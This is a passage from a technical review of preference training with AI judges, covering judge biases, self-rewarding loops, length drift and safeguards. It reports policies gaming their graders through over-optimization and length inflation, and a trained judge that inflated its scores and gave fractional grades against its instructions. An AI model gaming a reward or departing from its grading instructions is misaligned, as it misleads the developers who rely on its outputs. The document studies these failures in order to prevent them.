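Human labels also favor agreeable answers to some extent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often annotators preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF (a dataset from Anthropic), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. Much of the difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether human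 labels reward flattery seems to depend heavily on who the annotators are and what they are asked to do.

### Judges that favour their relatives

AI judges can show self-preference, meaning they favor their own answers, and this can extend to answers from models in the same family. The bias is hard to measure because a strong judge may also write the best answers, so its high scores for them may be deserved.

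Hard questions also make a judge look more biased toward its own answers than it is. A judge that gets a question wrong may prefer its own wrong answer because it makes the same mistake when grading. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often this happens with how often the judge prefers an equally wrong answer from another model of similar ability. If a judge picks its own wrong answers over correct ones 40 percent of the time, and the other model's wrong answers 37 percent of the time, only the 3-point difference is evidence of self-preference, and the other 37 points reflect poor grading.

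*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that still found a family bias, where judges favor models from their own family, after adjusting for quality. It also cites a study by Pombal and colleagues that found this bias even when judges followed a rubric, so a rubric does not fully remove it either.

In a related problem, *preference leakage*, a judge favours a model trained on the judge's own output. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tests for this by having several strong models generate training data, fine-tuning a separate student on each model's data, and using the same strong models to judge the students against each other. If, for example, one judge gives its own student 60 percent of the wins and another judge gives that student 45 percent on the same answers, the students' quality can't explain the gap. The students had no earlier instruction training, because that could have exposed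 them to other models' output.

If one policy writes all the answers to a prompt and the judge gives each the same bonus for coming from a related model, the bonus cancels in preference training, like any other prompt-level effect. It does not cancel when the answers come from a pool of many models, and the judge can then pull the policy towards its own family's answers. The offline dataset for Apertus 1.5 carried this risk because its judge had also written more than a fifth of the chosen answers.

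Sampling from a single policy does not fully remove the problem, because some samples may resemble the judge's own writing more than others. *Who Judges Matters* records how probable each answer is under the judge to see whether that probability explains family preference. If it does, training on a judge's labels could gradually shift a policy from another family toward the judge's style. However, none of these studies trains a policy on the affected labels.

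Choosing a judge from another model family removes the most direct form of self-preference and is easy when a suitable judge exists, but no experiment described here shows that it produces a better policy. It also doesn't remove biases that families share, such as a preference for longer answers, and neither does using a panel of judges from different families. The case for an unrelated judge is stronger in the final evaluation, where preference leakage could cause the judge used in training to score the policy higher than other judges would.

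### Answers the judge cannot check

A judge that can't solve a problem has trouble recognising a correct solution. On SimpleQA, one of the benchmarks Remeli and Hardt used, gpt-oss-20b answered 4.9 percent of the questions correctly, while o3 answered 59.3 percent. When the two marked answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers, o3's marks ranked the models being tested much more accurately than gpt-oss-20b's.

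These errors are often consistent. A judge that accepts trapped air as the reason ice floats will prefer answer C in the earlier example every time, so grading it again won't correct the error. If the policy sometimes gives that explanation, training will make it more common.

The error rate alone does not show how much harm such a judge will do. On JudgeBench, whose answers are objectively right or wrong, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 52.2 percent of the reasoning questions wrong, about what random guessing would give. After Lai and colleagues rewrote the wrong answers to exploit its biases, it got 52.5 percent wrong. They explain that a judge that is already guessing has little accuracy left to lose. But if a bias decides the guesses, the errors no longer cancel out over many pairs, so the policy would learn the bias even though about half of the labels would be wrong either way.

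Biases also caused many errors in the subject the judges otherwise graded best. Lai and colleagues found that error rates on the original answers were lowest in mathematics, but the rewritten answers raised them by 11.1 points on average, more than in any other subject. For such tasks, checking against known answers or with a program is safer than relying on a judge. For open-ended questions, where neither exists, an audit with expert labels can at least show which subjects the judge handles badly, so the developer can leave them out.

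### Correcting the labels with a few human ones

The other remedies described so far require the developer to know which feature biases the grader, but the correction by Xia and colleagues needs only a sample of pairs that both people and the grader have labelled.

In the running example, the grader prefers the longer answer in 60 percent of equally good pairs, while people would choose it in 50 percent. The correction removes this 10-point surplus even if nobody has identified length as the cause. With 500 such human labels and a grader that disagrees with people on 30 percent of the pairs, the estimated surplus would have a margin of error of about 5 points. Fewer disagreements would reduce that margin.

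Xia and colleagues tested this with correct labels for 20 percent of the pairs. In most of their experiments, they made the "AI labels" by flipping 40 percent of the correct labels at random, so the errors had no consistent direction. The last row of the table uses a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, as the grader and a larger Qwen model in place of people. The win rates are against reference answers, at a temperature of 0.1.

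| Task and source of errors | Plain DPO | Corrected DPO | DPO with all labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model as grader | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction closed about 90 percent of the gap between plain DPO and training on correct labels when the errors were random, but only about 60 percent with a real grader. The real-grader result in the last row is more relevant, although the larger Qwen model both supplied the trusted labels and judged the results. Xia and colleagues also don't compare their method with DPO on the correctly labelled 20 percent alone, so it is unclear how much the AI labels added.

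The corrected policy can only get as close to good judgement as the human labels do. If annotators also favour lists, length or agreement, the policy will learn to favour them too. Careful instructions for annotators, and a check for the features that tend to mislead them, therefore matter more for these few hundred labels than for any others in the dataset.

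## What happens when the model is sampled, graded and trained again?

Repeated preference training usually improves a model for two or three rounds, then the gains tend to shrink or reverse. In each round, developers sample new answers from the current policy, grade them, form pairs and train on those pairs. The trained policy then becomes the starting point for the next round, and usually its reference model too. Sampling new answers each round keeps the pairs close to on-policy, whereas a fixed dataset matches the policy less as the policy changes.

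Repeating this process also has risks. The policy's answers may become so alike that the grader can hardly tell them apart. The policy may also start giving kinds of answers on which nobody has checked the grader. A small bias may grow from round to round.

### Why a moving reference model lets a bias grow

If one round of training reaches the best policy for its objective, the new policy is

$$\pi_{k+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_k(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

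With the same grader in every round, T rounds therefore lead to

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{T r(x,y)/\beta}$$

T rounds of training have the same target as a single round with β divided by T. The KL penalty in each round limits only the distance from the previous round's policy, so the total distance from the original model can keep growing.

Repeating the training is useful if the grader is right. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that, when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, each round brings the policy closer to the best policy those preferences imply. But the grader's biases also compound with each round. If β is 0.5 and the grader picks the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time, the odds of the longer answer are multiplied by 2.25 in one round and by more than 11 in three.

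Real training stops short of this target. Developers can also remove the factor T by restarting each round from the original model and training it only on new data from the latest policy. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with personality traits such as misanthropy. In every round, the chosen answers came from the previous round's model and the rejected ones from the original model. The traits did not grow when each round restarted from the original model. But no grader labelled these pairs, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a grader's bias.

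### One model as writer and judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the policy as its own grader. They first fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A separate model wrote new prompts. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt and scored every answer three times on a five-point scale. It was then trained with DPO to prefer the answer with the highest average score to the one with the lowest. The first round of DPO used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

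| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length in characters | Agreement with human rankings, as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| After one round | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The answers more than doubled in length, and the win rates aren't corrected for length, so GPT-4's preference for long answers may explain part of the gain. In blind comparisons on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models. But scores fell on some tests with known answers, from 60.3 to 57.7 on GSM8K and from 57.5 to 53.1 on ARC-Challenge's science questions.

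The last column suggests that the model became a slightly better judge without further training in grading. But Yuan and colleagues measured this on a fixed set of human-ranked answers, so the result is weak evidence of how well the judge ranked the policy's newer and much longer answers.

Self-grading can also reinforce whatever the policy already tends to say. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simplified version in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current policy. Putting that reward into the formula above gives

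$$\pi_{k+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_k(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

Suppose β is 1 and there are two answers, with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. The first answer's probability rises to 69 percent after one round, 84 percent after two and 96 percent after three, whether or not the answer is correct.

A judge that follows written criteria bases its grade on more than the answer's probability, so it does not necessarily have this effect. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) cites several reports of models collapsing onto their initial majority answer when the reward came from agreement among their own answers or from their own confidence. Its theory does not cover models that judge their own answers.

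### Training the judge as well

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote answers, graded them, and then compared pairs of its own gradings and picked the more accurate one. These choices became preference pairs for training the model as a judge. Each of four rounds used 5,000 prompts, with seven answers per prompt and 11 gradings per answer.

To stop answers from getting longer, the method treats answers with similar scores as equally good. If the scores for a prompt run from 3 to 5 and the tolerance is 0.4, every answer above 4.2 counts as good and every answer below 3.8 as bad. The method uses the shortest good answer as the chosen one and the longest bad answer as the rejected one. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with average lengths in characters in brackets.

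| Round | Self-rewarding with length control | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% (1,943) | 25.5% (1,943) |
| 1 | 26.9% (1,983) | 27.9% (1,949) |
| 2 | 30.4% (1,940) | 32.7% (2,001) |
| 3 | 34.9% (1,967) | 35.5% (2,064) |
| 4 | 35.5% (2,005) | 39.4% (2,003) |

Answer lengths barely changed, so longer answers don't explain the gains. Without the length control, the fourth round of meta-rewarding produced answers of 2,212 characters.

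Training made the judge more generous. When the model compared two gradings with different scores, it picked the higher one 63 percent of the time in the first round and 98 percent in the second. As the judge trained on those choices, its average score for the same set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. The judge partly made up for this by giving scores such as 4.75, although its instructions asked for whole numbers. The researchers stopped training the judge after the second round.

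It is also unclear how much the judge improved. On 170 pairs of answers from the original Llama model, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4 percent of the time, up from 56.0 percent before any of this training. With so few pairs, the difference could easily be chance. Agreement with human rankings rose at first but did not keep rising, which the paper attributes to the policy's answers moving away from the ones people had ranked.

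A five-point scale makes the ceiling worse. In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried Yuan and colleagues' grading prompt on several small models, which often gave both answers in a pair the same score. With that prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct picked the better answer in only 31.9 percent of RewardBench pairs, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, presumably because ties counted as errors. It reached 69.1 percent when they instead asked it whether each answer was suitable and compared its probabilities of answering "Yes".

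### When answers grow alike

A grader ranks answers less accurately when they are closer in quality, even if the grader hasn't changed. Suppose the quality of a prompt's answers and the grader's errors both have a standard deviation of 1. In the bell-curve model from earlier, the within-prompt correlation is 0.71, and the grader orders 75 percent of random pairs correctly. If the spread in quality falls to a third of that, the correlation drops to 0.32 and the share of correct pairs to 60 percent. The chosen answer's average lead in true quality shrinks almost sevenfold, because the answers are closer together and the grader picks the better one less often.

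Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed a decline of this kind in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They ran four rounds of self-rewarding training on Llama-3.1-8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers from each round. The average gap between the scores shrank by a factor of nine, and the policy's internal representations of the two answers became more similar.

They argue that this makes the DPO gradient vanish, because the part of the gradient that gives its direction satisfies

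$$\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \rVert \le C\, \lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$$

Here *h_w* and *h_l* are the internal representations of the two answers. C depends on the pair, so the bound guarantees a vanishing gradient only if C stays bounded as the answers converge. In practice, the policy kept improving while the gap shrank.

Their remedy takes the rejected answer from the original model whenever that model's worst answer scores lower than the current policy's worst. The table compares length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with and without this change. The untrained policy's win rate was 8.7 percent.

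| Round | Self-rewarding | Rejected answers from the original model where worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3% | 14.4% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 21.0% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 24.8% |
| 4 | 19.9% | 25.7% |

A second change improves the chosen answers. In each round, Wang and colleagues first train a temporary model on the pairs, then use its best answers as the chosen answers where they beat the policy's own. With both changes, the policy reached 27.9 percent after two rounds, which took about as much computation as four ordinary rounds. Most of the gain therefore came from the rejected answers.

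This works against the reason for repeating the loop, because the original model's answers become more off-policy with every round. As in delta learning, the policy may also learn differences in habits between the two models. The full method's answers averaged 2,063 characters, compared with 1,882 for ordinary self-rewarding.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed models through the stages of ordinary post-training and found that their answers became more alike in meaning while a measure of varied wording stayed stable or even rose. A check that counts shared words could therefore miss the growing similarity. A rising tie rate is a better warning, but it isn't proof, because answers may also tie when they are all correct, as *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) points out.

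### Drift in length and other features

Answer length can grow quickly. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a policy trained for three rounds without a length penalty wrote answers nearly three times as long as GPT-4's, with meaningless repetition. Its raw win rate rose rapidly, but its length-controlled win rate in the third round was only 12 percent. With the penalty, answers did not become much longer.

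*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, from June 2025, looks for drift in features besides length. It sorts the reasons for preferring an answer into five areas, such as tone and informativeness, with five features in each. GPT-4o picked the most prominent feature of each answer, and the researchers compared the distribution of these features with the policy's distribution before the repeated rounds. After four rounds on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the distribution had shifted, whether the pairs were labelled with an outside reward model or with the policy's own log-ratios.

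The correction, called PFP, is meant to keep the mix of features constant. GPT-4o first infers which features probably decided the preference in each of 10,000 examples from the AI-labelled UltraFeedback dataset, and a small classifier learns to predict suitable features for new prompts. The classifier predicts common features too often. It chose depth as the main aspect of informativeness for 82 percent of prompts, compared with 65 percent in the original data. An adjustment brings the overall shares back towards the original ones, and it lowered depth's share to 61 percent. A language model then turns each prompt's features into two versions of instructions for the policy, so that the two sampled answers don't become too similar.

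PFP reached a length-controlled win rate of 15.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2, with answers averaging 1,187 characters. Ordinary repeated DPO with the outside reward model reached 13.1 percent with an average of 1,709 characters, and the version that used the policy's own log-ratios reached 14.2 percent with 2,412. The paper also measured how often each policy's log-ratios favoured the answers that people had labelled more harmless or more honest. With PFP, this accuracy rose from 47 to 73 percent for harmlessness and from 63 to 81 percent for honesty, while it fell for both other methods.

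GPT-4o supplied the original feature labels and also measured the drift, so the feature measurements are less independent than they look. Keeping the mix of features constant isn't always desirable. If the original labels favour formal answers too strongly, PFP preserves that preference. It may also hinder a policy that needs to become more concise.

### Five training runs on a very small model

*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, the November 2026 experiment on natural-sounding Chinese described earlier, shows how a promising first result can hide a bias. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts. The judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, compared 382 pairs of answers in both orders and gave the same verdict both times for 307 of them. Of these, 240 pairs from 24 prompts were available for training, and the other 67, from eight prompts,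 were held out.

The first run trained on only 89 pairs and took four and a half minutes. In 24 held-out comparisons with the untrained model, the trained model won 18, lost 2 and tied 4. Repetition fell from 11.4 percent to zero, but the median answer also shrank from 237 characters to 151.

Each of the next four runs, which the paper calls iterations, started again from the same base model and used the same pool of answers. The runs therefore show the effect of repeatedly adjusting a training recipe, not of training a policy on its own new samples. The second run used all 240 pairs and produced the collapse to 75 characters. A preset length limit ruled out this policy before any blind comparison.

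The repair adds a term that rewards the policy for imitating the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{w}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

With *w* at 0.1, the policy won 77 percent of comparisons with the untrained model, counting ties as half. In a direct comparison, it did no better than the policy from the first run. The length repair is also less certain than the earlier figures suggest, because the paper gives the repaired policy's median length as 213 characters in the text but 156 in the table. The untrained model's median was 237.

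The paper calls the length collapse a "Goodhart" failure, after the economist Charles Goodhart's law that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. An earlier experiment in the paper had a related problem. A reward based on the rhythm of synthesised speech picked answers that scored closer to human writing, but a human rater preferred those answers in only 8 of 16 comparisons and the judge preferred them in 9 of 16, about what chance would give.

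This evidence is all very small-scale. The 18 wins came from eight prompts in a single genre, and the same judge labelled the training pairs and decided the wins. The experiment is stronger evidence that a judge's bias can reach a policy within minutes of training than that the policy's writing improved.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Developers can update the grader, restart from the original policy, audit the grader again, keep a second grader for checking, stop early, or add tasks with verifiable answers.

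Updating the grader addresses *over-optimization*, in which a policy's score from a fixed grader keeps rising after its true quality has stopped improving. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated training in simulation, with a trusted reward model standing in for human judgement. Over-optimization decreased each round as the graders came closer to the trusted model, but it never disappeared, and the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most robust choice, although it left the policy less room to improve.

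The source of the new labels probably matters. A trusted model supplied them in the simulation, whereas in meta-rewarding they came from the judge's evaluations of its own gradings. That judge became more biased even as the policy's win rate rose.

None of these studies tests whether auditing the grader on each round's samples improves the policy. Wang and colleagues came closest. They had GPT-4o-mini score each round's pairs, which showed the gap shrinking, but they did not use those scores to decide when to change the grader. Yuan and colleagues and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tested their judges on fixed answers, which would miss a decline in how well the judges grade the policy's newest answers. Auditing four rounds, with 200 prompts and four answers per prompt in each round, would take 3,200 trusted labels.

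A second grader that never labels training pairs can reveal when a policy has learned the first grader's quirks. Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2 this way to choose among checkpoints, but they did not compare the results with a run without this check. A second grader would also miss any bias it shares with the first. Another remedy is to replace the training grader with a stronger one. Wang and colleagues got better results with an outside judge of 13 billion parameters than with self-grading, though one of 6 billion did about as well as self-grading. In the meta-rewarding experiment, a 34-billion-parameter reward model did worse than self-grading in the first round.

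*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) trained two models for three rounds with an LLM judge, and its results clearly support stopping early.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |

By the third round, the Llama model's length-controlled win rate was lower than before the repeated training began. These runs reused the same prompts in every round, which may have made the decline start sooner. A model trained with meta-rewarding, which used new prompts each round, was still improving in its fourth. A fixed number of rounds is therefore a poor stopping rule. A developer could evaluate the policy after every round and return to the best earlier version. Zephyr's uncorrected win rate peaked a round later than its length-controlled one, so the choice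 of measure affects when to stop.

Mixing verified tasks into the preference data is the least tested of these safeguards. The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning. In *Two is better than one* (2026), a model trained on a single reward computed from its own outputs collapsed. From step 120 onwards, it solved no GSM8K problem in eight attempts at each, and no problem from MATH500, a harder mathematics test, in 16. A model trained on several such rewards, with a limit on how far the policy could move, reached 89.9 percent on GSM8K, about the same as the 89.1 percent for a model trained on known answers. None of these models was trained on both known answers and a judge's preferences. Even if that combination works for mathematics, it may do little to stop training on a judge's preferences from making the policy's chat answers longer or more flattering.
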